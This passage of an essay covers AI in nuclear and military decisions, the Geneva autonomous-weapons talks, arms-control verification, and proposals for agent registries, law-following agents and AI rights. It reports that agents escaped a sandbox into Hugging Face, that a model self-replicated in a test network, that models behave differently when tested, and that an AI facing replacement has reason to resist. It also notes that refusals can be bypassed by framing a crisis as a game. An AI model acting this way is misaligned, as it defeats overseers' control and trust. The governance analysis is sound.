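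Models may also behave differently because they are playing a game. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same decision was a move in an academic game, all nine models took part. A model that would destroy a country in a game may therefore refuse to help destroy a real one. But a military user could get around the refusal by describing a real crisis as an exercise. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that testing a model's values can itself change its answers.

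### Models in military planning

In Axios's *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. One public example is Thunderforge, a system of AI agents that helps American military staff draft and compare plans. The Pentagon gave the main contract in March 2025 to Scale AI, which is also one of the organisations behind the nuclear benchmark.

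Much less is public about early-warning systems, the satellites and radars that look for incoming missiles. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, said that AI would help commanders to decide but must never decide for them. No nuclear-armed government appears to have said that it uses a language model to judge whether an attack is real, but such systems are secret, so this is only weak evidence that none does.

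### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was political and included no means of inspection. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements, according to Jensen and colleagues.

The principle has survived a change of American president. In September 2026 American and Chinese experts proposed safeguards that build on it, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel for AI safety. After the two met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed on human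 involvement in military decisions more generally.

Bessent described this agreement in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would start without a human. The second version would not cover a small cyber operation that the other side might mistake for the start of a large one. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

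Other nuclear diplomacy is in a poor state. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. At a three-way meeting in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought but made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear forces than on the forces themselves. That seems plausible, since a promise to keep humans in charge does not require anyone to give up weapons. But such a promise is very hard to verify, because an inspector cannot see how far a president relied on a computer's advice.

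### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, was responsible for passing warnings up the chain of command. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

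He was unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. But he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had detected nothing. The radar could not yet have detected a real attack, so he had to wait several minutes to find out whether he was right. The satellites had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

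Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too. But he kept a false report from using up the few minutes they would have had to decide. A program that automatically forwarded every alarm would have been faster and much more dangerous.

A modern language model might reach the same conclusion as Petrov from the same facts, partly because its training text includes many articles about him. This familiarity could be a weakness. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that had merely memorised Petrov's reasoning could dismiss a real attack with five missiles. Such an attack is easier to imagine now than in 1983, since a senior Pentagon official has said that the United States will focus on limited nuclear options.

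Petrov was waiting for radar evidence, and neither better reasoning nor a requirement for human approval could have made up for the lack of it. Even with humans making every decision, an officer could have passed on the alarm and a frightened leader could have ordered retaliation. The United States looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar. Governments could apply the same rule to AI by refusing to act on a model's warning until a source that uses neither the same data nor the same model confirms it.

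## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A government can adopt that rule about warnings on its own. It is much less likely to give up a useful weapon unless its rivals do the same, and that takes diplomacy. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

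### From 2014 to November 2026

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people stay responsible for using them because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

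Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against. It passed a second a year later by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both but against a third in 2025. These resolutions led to reports and consultations, but not to treaty negotiations.

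In 2023 the CCW parties gave the expert group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), which left open whether the result would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, a day late, the parties agreed that the group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group has until 2028, and the parties will choose between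 a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting.

The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. The ambassador is partly right, because the group must now draft a whole instrument instead of a list of elements. But any party can still reject the draft in 2028.

### What the September text covers

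Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". The system must be "capable" of finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without its operator stepping in.

The description depends mostly on the word "capable". On the group's last day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put on record that only a system's abilities count, not its purpose, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also explained an exception for attacks on a specific group of targets. A weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a particular column of tanks that officers have picked out, but falls inside if they tell it to find any tanks in the valley, because the weapon then selects which objects to attack.

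In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the law scholar Aurel Sari finds a problem with the words "operating together" in the Geneva talks' characterization of autonomous weapons. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. That excluded, for example, a weather station whose data helps a missile battery that could fire without it. The final wording might include any sensor or data-analysis program that could feed into an attack. States might then have to give such programs the legal review that new weapons require. On that reading, a general-purpose language model that helps choose targets could count as part of a weapon.

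The parties agree that humans must exercise control but disagree on what that means. An earlier draft required "context-appropriate human judgment and control", while the final text refers to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey accepted the new wording on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

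Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. France listed subjects that still need work, including reviewing weapons after they are modified and limiting a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These gaps matter a lot for software, because an army may update it many times after the first legal review.

### Who wants what

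The positions below come mainly from JURIST and from speeches at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, contains the speeches.

| State or group | Position on a binding treaty | Reasons and demands |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed immediate negotiations | The law of war did not anticipate machines that choose targets |
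| France | Open to negotiations, would accept less | Prohibit some systems and regulate the rest |
| China | Wants rules to develop by consensus | Any new mandate must be acceptable to everyone |
| India | Wants more discussion first | Rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back research |
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms | States should first work out how existing law applies |
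| Russia | Opposed | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own form of control |
| Turkey | Opposed | The group's work should not lead to a treaty |

In 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would barely restrict it. Under China's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if, among other things, nobody can switch it off once it has started, and few armies would want such a weapon.

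Support for a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later the number was above 70, according to Automated Decision Research. By November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the talks require consensus, so they cannot agree on a treaty while Russia objects, however many other states support one.

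### Why the talks are slow

Consensus also affects the text long before the final vote, because negotiators who know that one objection can block agreement tend to remove whatever might provoke it. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned in March 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". Negotiators also had little time to meet. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year, and in November 2025 the annual meeting of the parties lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

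Defining autonomous weapons is hard partly because states expect to be bound by the definition. A broad definition could include air-defence guns that navies have used for decades, while a narrow one, like China's, could exclude everything that armies are likely to buy.

Military interest is probably the largest obstacle. An enemy can stop a radio-controlled drone by jamming its signal, but a drone that recognises its target can finish the attack without a signal, which is very useful in a war like Ukraine's. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few cases, though not yet on a large scale. Russia and the United States develop AI weapons and want more freedom to do so.

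| Date | In Geneva | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The parties set up the expert group | AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| November 2019 | The parties endorse the eleven principles | OpenAI releases the full version of GPT-2, which can write a plausible page of text |
| July–September 2026 | The group agrees on a working description of the weapons | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face on their own |

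This comparison is slightly unfair to the diplomats. A rule that people remain responsible for an attack works as well for GPT-2 as for a modern agent, and it would be foolish to rewrite the law of war for every new model. The definition of an autonomous weapon is more likely to become outdated, because the weapons will change while states argue about it.

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW's consensus rule did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty, but the last American maker of cluster bombs, Textron, stopped producing them in 2016, partly because the political climate had turned against them. In 2025, however, five European countries near Russia, including Poland and Finland, moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared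 an invasion. A ban without the major powers can make a weapon disreputable, but states may abandon the ban when they feel threatened.

### What made the INF Treaty work

A treaty that limits weapons needs parties that control them, something inspectors can count, a way to inspect it, and a response to cheating. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had nearly all of these. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and only those two governments controlled the missiles.

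The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of their missiles and where they were. Inspectors checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and for 13 years could return at short notice to look for hidden ones. Inspectors from each country also lived outside the other's factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors at the gate could X-ray shipments leaving the plant. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

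The treaty's main weakness was its response to cheating. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Still, the treaty had removed a whole class of missiles for a generation.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The treaty's binding promise evidently had little effect without a way to check compliance.

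### Inspecting software

Suppose an inspector visits a warehouse and correctly reports that it holds 10,000 drones, all of which need a pilot. That night the army loads target-recognition software onto one drone and copies it to the others. By morning the army has 10,000 autonomous weapons, even though the report was accurate at the time of the visit.

Paragraph 25 does not solve this. If the drones were already "capable" before the update, almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor would count as an autonomous weapon. If they were not, a quick software update is enough to change their legal status. Destroying the software would not solve the problem either, because nobody can prove they have deleted every copy.

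An alternative is to check how armies use the weapons. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that each weapon should record evidence of human control for every attack, such as what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the recording secret but immediately give a treaty organisation the recording's hash, a short code computed from the file. If another state later questioned the attack, the army would hand the recording to inspectors, who would compute the code again, since any change to the file would produce a different code.

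This would catch an army that altered its records afterwards, but not one that never recorded an attack or staged a false recording at the time. Inspectors would therefore also need wreckage or witnesses to show which attacks had taken place. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed banning autonomous systems that target people. Such a ban might be a little easier to check, since a dead soldier is better evidence of what a weapon attacks than a computer file. But the wreckage of a drone may not reveal whether a person or a program chose the target.

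### Counting chips instead

Since software is so hard to count, some researchers would count the hardware that produces it. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings, use a great deal of electricity and come from very few factories. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how governments could use them to verify limits on training:

1. Governments track the chips from the factory, so that they know who owns them.
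2. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
3. The owner keeps records of every large training run.
4. Inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the records.

The sample can be small. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and secretly uses 500 of them, or 5%, for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks 50 at random has a chance of about

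1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

of finding at least one. If the company uses only 50 chips, the chance falls to about 22%, though training would then take much longer.

These calculations apply only to chips that the inspector knows about. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced they had broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. A country could also build a secret data centre, though a very large one would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

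The fingerprints depend on chips that their owners cannot tamper with, but owners have years of physical access to the chips. In October 2025 researchers showed that they could defeat the secure modes of Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Companies would also worry that inspectors might steal their models. As training methods improve, a chip limit that is strict today may allow a much more powerful model in a few years.

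| | INF missiles | Targeting software | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls them? | Two governments | Armies, companies and private individuals | Mostly large companies |
| Can inspectors count them? | Yes | No | Yes, if the owner has declared them |
| What can change after an inspection? | The owner can build more, slowly | The owner can copy or update it in minutes | The owner can run something else on them |
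| What can other states do about cheating? | Leave and rebuild | Leave, if they can prove it | Stop selling chips to the cheat |

Chip inspections look promising for an agreement between the United States and China to slow the training of the largest models. They would do little to control autonomous weapons, because a program that recognises tanks can run on a small processor inside a drone. They would also do little to control an agent like the one in the Medicare portal, because running one agent takes far less hardware than training its model.

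### Accidents across borders

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers weapons, so it does not apply to an agent that breaks into a foreign system by accident. The most useful precedent may be the reporting of nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By October, an international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force. It requires a government whose accident may affect other countries to tell them what happened, where and when.

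Governments reached that agreement within months, partly because nobody had to give up anything valuable. A similar agreement for AI could require a government to report when a break-in happened, which systems were involved, whether the agent is still running, and who can stop it. But the victim of a break-in may not notice it, as Services Australia apparently didn't, whereas Sweden could detect the fallout itself. A government can report only what it knows, so it would first have to make its own companies report to it.

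An agreement on AI incidents could also borrow from a 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. A government did not have to be sure what had happened, or admit fault, before calling. That would suit AI incidents well, because it can take time to find out which agents were involved. At Hugging Face it took nine days. The new agreement could add that a notice is not an admission under the rules of state responsibility, which would give governments one less reason to stay silent.

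Early notice would also make an innocent explanation more believable. If a government reports an escaped agent before the victim notices, it is probably telling the truth, since a spy would have no reason to reveal a successful operation. The same explanation would be much less convincing after an accusation.

Hotlines let governments ask each other questions during a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Khrushchev's messages had taken almost 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. They chose written messages over a telephone, partly to avoid mistakes in translation. In 2013 the two governments extended their crisis channels to cyber incidents, and in 2016 the Obama administration used one to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

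A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials tend to treat hotlines as a way to prevent accidents, while Chinese officials have often treated contact as a favour they can withdraw when relations are bad.

American and Chinese officials held a first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round under Biden. The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 is therefore an advance, at least on paper. It will need technical staff on both sides who can answer at night and who know whom to call at their own country's laboratories. A diplomat who has to email OpenAI or DeepSeek for information the next morning would be little help to a power company with an AI agent in its network.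 The two governments could test the channel by running a drill with an invented incident, which would reveal no secrets.

### Voluntary norms

The American case for voluntary norms is stronger than its critics usually admit. Governments can agree on them faster and revise them as the technology changes. Military powers that would never sign a treaty might accept them, and officers from different countries can compare how they test weapons without first agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons. Legal form may matter less than whether others can detect a breach. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, yet between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear bomb, and seismographs detected each test. The treaty banning biological weapons was binding, but nobody could verify compliance, and the Soviet Union broke it.

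The record of voluntary norms on software is worse. In July 2015 a UN expert group that included Russia agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. That December hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Major powers sometimes reject even voluntary texts. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

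A treaty has advantages even without inspections. Many countries have to write its rules into their own criminal law, which gives prosecutors and military lawyers something to enforce, and banks and manufacturers may avoid a banned weapon, as Textron eventually did. The strongest objection to voluntary norms for weapons is that they give an army very little reason to risk defeat. An army that gives up autonomous drones while its enemy jams its radios may lose the battle. By contrast, a government that reports an escaped agent usually gains, because it avoids retaliation for something it did not intend.

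## Proposed repairs: identifiers, registries and law-following agents

A government that promises to report escaped agents must first find out whose they are. Most AI safety work tries to improve the agent itself. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare that work to driver training and point out that safe roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. They propose similar systems around AI agents. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company, some would control how agents interact with websites and each other, and some would detect harm and undo it.

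### Checking an agent at the checkout

The systems that tie actions to people would restore the assumption that somebody can identify the actor. Suppose Ruth, whose agent once hired a second agent without telling her, wants another old map, and this time the dealer accepts agents. With the tools that Chan and colleagues describe, the purchase might go like this:

1. Ruth proves her identity to the company behind her agent, and signs a permission to buy one map for up to $200 by Friday.
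2. The company issues an ID to the copy of the agent that is working for her. The ID carries her permission and some certificates, which are signed statements about the agent, such as which tools it can use.
3. The agent enters the dealer's site through an "agent channel", which keeps its traffic apart from that of human visitors, and presents the ID.
4. The dealer's computer checks that the signatures are genuine, that nobody has cancelled the ID and that the permission covers a $180 map. Apart from a delivery address, the dealer learns only that a verified customer is behind the agent. The company keeps her name unless a court orders it to reveal it.
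5. Both sides store the ID with the receipt. If the agent malfunctioned and bought the wrong map, the payment company can reverse the sale on terms that the dealer accepted in advance.

If Ruth's agent hires a helper again, the helper's ID would lead back to her agent's, and the dealer's log would show both agents instead of just her password.

The strongest objection is that a valid ID is little evidence of how the agent will behave. The check would also pass a thief using a stolen ID, or an agent following hidden instructions it read on a web page. Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One researcher found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than the others. Chan and colleagues respond that certificates should contain only testable claims, and that certifiers need supervision too.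 An ID would still be useful after a theft, because investigators could use it to find a company to question, and that company could cancel it.

The agent channel has become harder to introduce since 2025. Chan and colleagues expected agents to use one because they had trouble with websites designed for people, but warned that this trouble might not last. Muse and its competitors now shop on ordinary websites, so a dealer would have to offer agents something better, such as faster service, or find a way to block them from the website people use.

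### Identity standards and government programmes

Parts of this system already exist. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives a company's agents their own accounts. In autumn 2025, Visa and Google each announced a protocol that lets a shopping agent show a merchant signed evidence about itself or about what its customer has approved.

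Blycha and colleagues write that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised it. They also report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised.

Government programmes are at an early stage. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to limit what each agent can access and to make its identity traceable. The next month NIST, the American standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on how organisations should identify and authorise agents. The European Union will require providers of certain high-risk AI systems to register them in a public database, but it has postponed its rules for such systems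 until at least December 2027. Most AI agents probably fall outside that category.

Adoption figures are hard to interpret. Organisations have registered 50 million agents with Microsoft, but those agents are listed in the organisations' own directories, where an outsider such as a map dealer cannot look them up.

### Compulsory registration

Blycha and colleagues want a public version of such a directory. Their November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would make registration a condition of doing business, as it already is for companies and for ships on international voyages. It has four main parts:

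- **A registry.** Every agent that does anything consequential has an entry linked to a legally responsible person or company. The public can look up the agent but not the person's name, which the registrar discloses only as the law allows.
- **Machine-readable terms.** The responsible person signs a document that sets out what the agent may do, in ordinary language and in a form that a computer can apply.
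- **A run-time check.** Before each governed act, a program called the legal interlock compares the act with those terms. It can allow the act, refuse it or send it to a person for a decision.
- **Revocation.** The responsible person or the system can cancel the agent's authority. The cancellation spreads to every agent that received authority from it, and other registered parties stop dealing with them.

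Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent may spend $10,000 a month with approved suppliers. It can authorize a sub-agent to spend $2,000, but that sub-agent cannot pass on $3,000, because authority can only shrink along the chain. If the purchasing agent tries to place a $12,000 order, the interlock blocks the order or refers it to the hospital's manager. If the agent loses its connection to the system, it can keep working under its last set of terms until they expire.

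The registry would help courts find a responsible person, and the interlock would address the assumption that actors move at human speed. People would make most decisions in advance, and software would apply them in time, as circuit breakers do on stock exchanges.

The hardest question is whether the interlock would hold against a capable agent. OpenAI could have registered its hacking test with sensible terms, such as permission to attack only practice targets, but the agents got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Blycha and colleagues would answer that a company can put the interlock where the agent cannot reach it. They point to a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an escaping agent. That is better than relying on the agent to obey, but OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to be out of its agents' control.

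Some terms are also hard to turn into code. A spending limit is easy, but "act in the patient's interest" is not, so the proposal has another AI model judge such clauses. A manager who receives hundreds of requests a day may approve them without reading them, and the system would still record each approval. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their claims about preventing failures as design claims. They are running simulations on a supercomputer but have not yet published the results. They also invite governments to confidential commercial discussions, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than their own.

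A simpler register might bring much of the benefit. Blycha and colleagues describe a three-level scheme from the law professor Kevin Werbach. The lowest level gives an agent a number, the middle one names a responsible deployer and offers some legal protection in return, and the highest requires a bond, which victims could collect from even if the operator had disappeared.

Any registry must also stop an operator from abandoning a bad record. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, describe how an agent could keep its skills and money while dropping the identity tied to its debts and sanctions. They propose credentials that nobody can transfer to another agent, which would stop an operator from buying a clean record. The operator could still get one by registering again, unless the registry also limited registrations by the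 people behind the agent.

### Training agents to obey the law

Institutions rely on people who refuse illegal orders. A police officer ordered to arrest an opposition leader can refuse, and may go to prison for obeying. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) warns that a government could replace such officers with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals without regard to the law. The paper argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal acts, at least in high-stakes work such as government.

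According to an explanation quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), agency law assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law, which makes it harder for a principal to gain by sending someone else to do harm. Suing afterwards is a poor substitute for that duty when the principal is a government, because officials and states often have immunity.

Earlier scholars mostly imagined that programmers would translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can already read statutes, and expect future agents to track changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Kolt connects law-following agents to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system treat its rules as standards for their own conduct, rather than merely weighing the penalties for breaking them. An agent that treated the law this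 way would obey it even if fines did not deter it.

The law is often unclear, however. After the two rulings on Perplexity, a cautious law-following agent might have stopped shopping on Amazon in March 2026 and started again in August. Other laws depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that this concept does not transfer easily to software. O'Keefe and colleagues partly avoid the problem by focusing on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. That works for murder or election fraud, but hacking is also a serious crime, and judges can disagree about whether a visit to a website is authorised.

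Countries' laws also conflict. Thailand makes it a crime to insult the king, which many other countries treat as ordinary political speech. An agent that obeyed every country's laws would censor people everywhere, but if it obeyed only the laws of its user's country, it might commit a crime against somebody abroad. Blycha and colleagues propose that each agent's terms specify which countries' laws apply to each activity. Somebody would still have to choose those countries, but the choice would seldom matter for theft or fraud, which almost every country forbids.

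An agent that obeyed every law would obey unjust ones. In 1850 the Fugitive Slave Act let American officials order bystanders to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and such an agent would have helped. In his 2022 post *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe replied to critics that he did not want AI to follow all laws, only a defined set of rules that people had made. An agent that refuses illegal acts also doesn't have to carry out every legal order, so a developer could train it to refuse cruel ones as well. This is a good answer when a law merely permits cruelty, but when a law commands it, whoever chooses the rules has to decide whether the agent should disobey. That could be a company executive or a minister in the government that passed the law.

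It is also hard to know whether the training has worked. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law can improve its behaviour in some tests. But models often recognise a test and act differently, and a very capable agent might avoid only the violations that people can detect. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before a government gives an agent any power, it should verify that the agent obeys the law even when ordered to break it. That is the right test to demand, though nobody can yet run it reliably on a model that recognises it as a test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars without trying to present a consensus.

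Not every developer's rules give priority to legal compliance. Kolt found that Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the document that guides the model's behaviour, did not list legal compliance among its "hard constraints". A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a government could in principle require every model's constitution to begin with a section that takes precedence over the rest. Such a rule would need to cover testing, because testers who switch off safeguards to measure a model's full hacking ability, as OpenAI did, would have the same reason to switch off its habit of obeying laws against hacking.

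### Giving agents something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. They define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable tasks. These rights would restore the assumption that a court can punish the actor, because an agent with property and business partners has something to lose.

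Salib and Goldstein consider an AI agent that has no rights. If its goals match its owner's only 40% of the time, the owner will want to replace it with one that matches 80% of the time. The agent expects this, so it has a reason to resist. Threatening to shut it down for breaking the law adds little, since it expects to be shut down anyway. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In this table of invented values, the first number in each cell is the result for people and the second is for the AI.

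| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI has the same payoffs, so both attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve this, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. They say a peace treaty would fail too, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. They therefore propose many small contracts, in which people might, for example, give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Suppose trade adds 4 to each side's result when both keep the peace, so that the top left cell becomes 7, 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings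 only 5, so a side that expects peace now does better by keeping it. But a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade would be far larger over time, which would make it more worthwhile to risk trusting the other side.

The main practical objection is that companies could use their agents to avoid liability. Suppose a company gives a trading agent $1,000 to hold as its own assets, and the agent causes $1 million of harm. If the victim can sue only the agent, they cannot recover the other $999,000. Chaffer and colleagues see the same danger in agents that can change identity, and compare them to shell companies that have no assets to seize. Air Canada has already made a similar argument, claiming that it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

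Giving an agent rights need not relieve its maker of any duties, however. An employee can be sued for a wrong committed at work, and the employer usually has to pay as well. Legislatures could apply the same rule to agents, and require a bond or insurance before an agent may own anything. Those conditions would largely answer the objection. Kolt raises a harder objection, that companies have used their legal rights to influence the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest, and agents with broad rights could do the same.

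Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent a court from treating an AI agent as a legal person, but may not stop the agent from acting through a company, which already is one. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control a limited liability company that has no human members. The company would own the property and sign the contracts.

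### Agents that never register

All four proposals work best on agents whose operators want to obey the law. A criminal won't register an agent, and can remove law-following training from a model that anyone can download. An escaped agent may be registered but have no reason to reveal it.

Blycha and colleagues propose an admission rule, under which businesses refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove it is registered. One company can adopt the rule without waiting for others. As more businesses adopted it, unregistered agents would find it increasingly hard to rent computers, receive payments or sell their work.

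How many would have to join depends on what the agent needs. Suppose an agent can try 20 hosting companies and needs only one that does not check. If each company has a 90% chance of checking, independently of the others, the agent's chance of finding a host is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If 99% check, the chance falls to about 18%. An agent that looked for careless hosts instead of choosing at random would have a higher chance. The rule is much stronger where the agent has no choice of partner, as when a fraudster who wants the money in Ruth's bank account has to deal with Ruth's bank.

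Refusing service also does nothing against an agent that never asks for it. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, used stolen credentials and software flaws. In an Anthropic experiment that Blycha and colleagues cite, a freely downloadable model copied itself to all eight computers in a test network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the break-in step trivial, so the result shows only what such a model could do once it can break in. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system would not protect the computers themselves, which is a job for ordinary security.

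The rule might have helped at Hugging Face, though less directly. If the outside storage service that OpenAI's agents used had accepted only registered agents, it could have turned them away or recorded that they belonged to OpenAI. But this would have worked only if the service could tell that the customer was an agent. Puzzles meant to check that visitors are human are unreliable, so a service that wants to keep out unregistered agents may have to ask everyone for proof.

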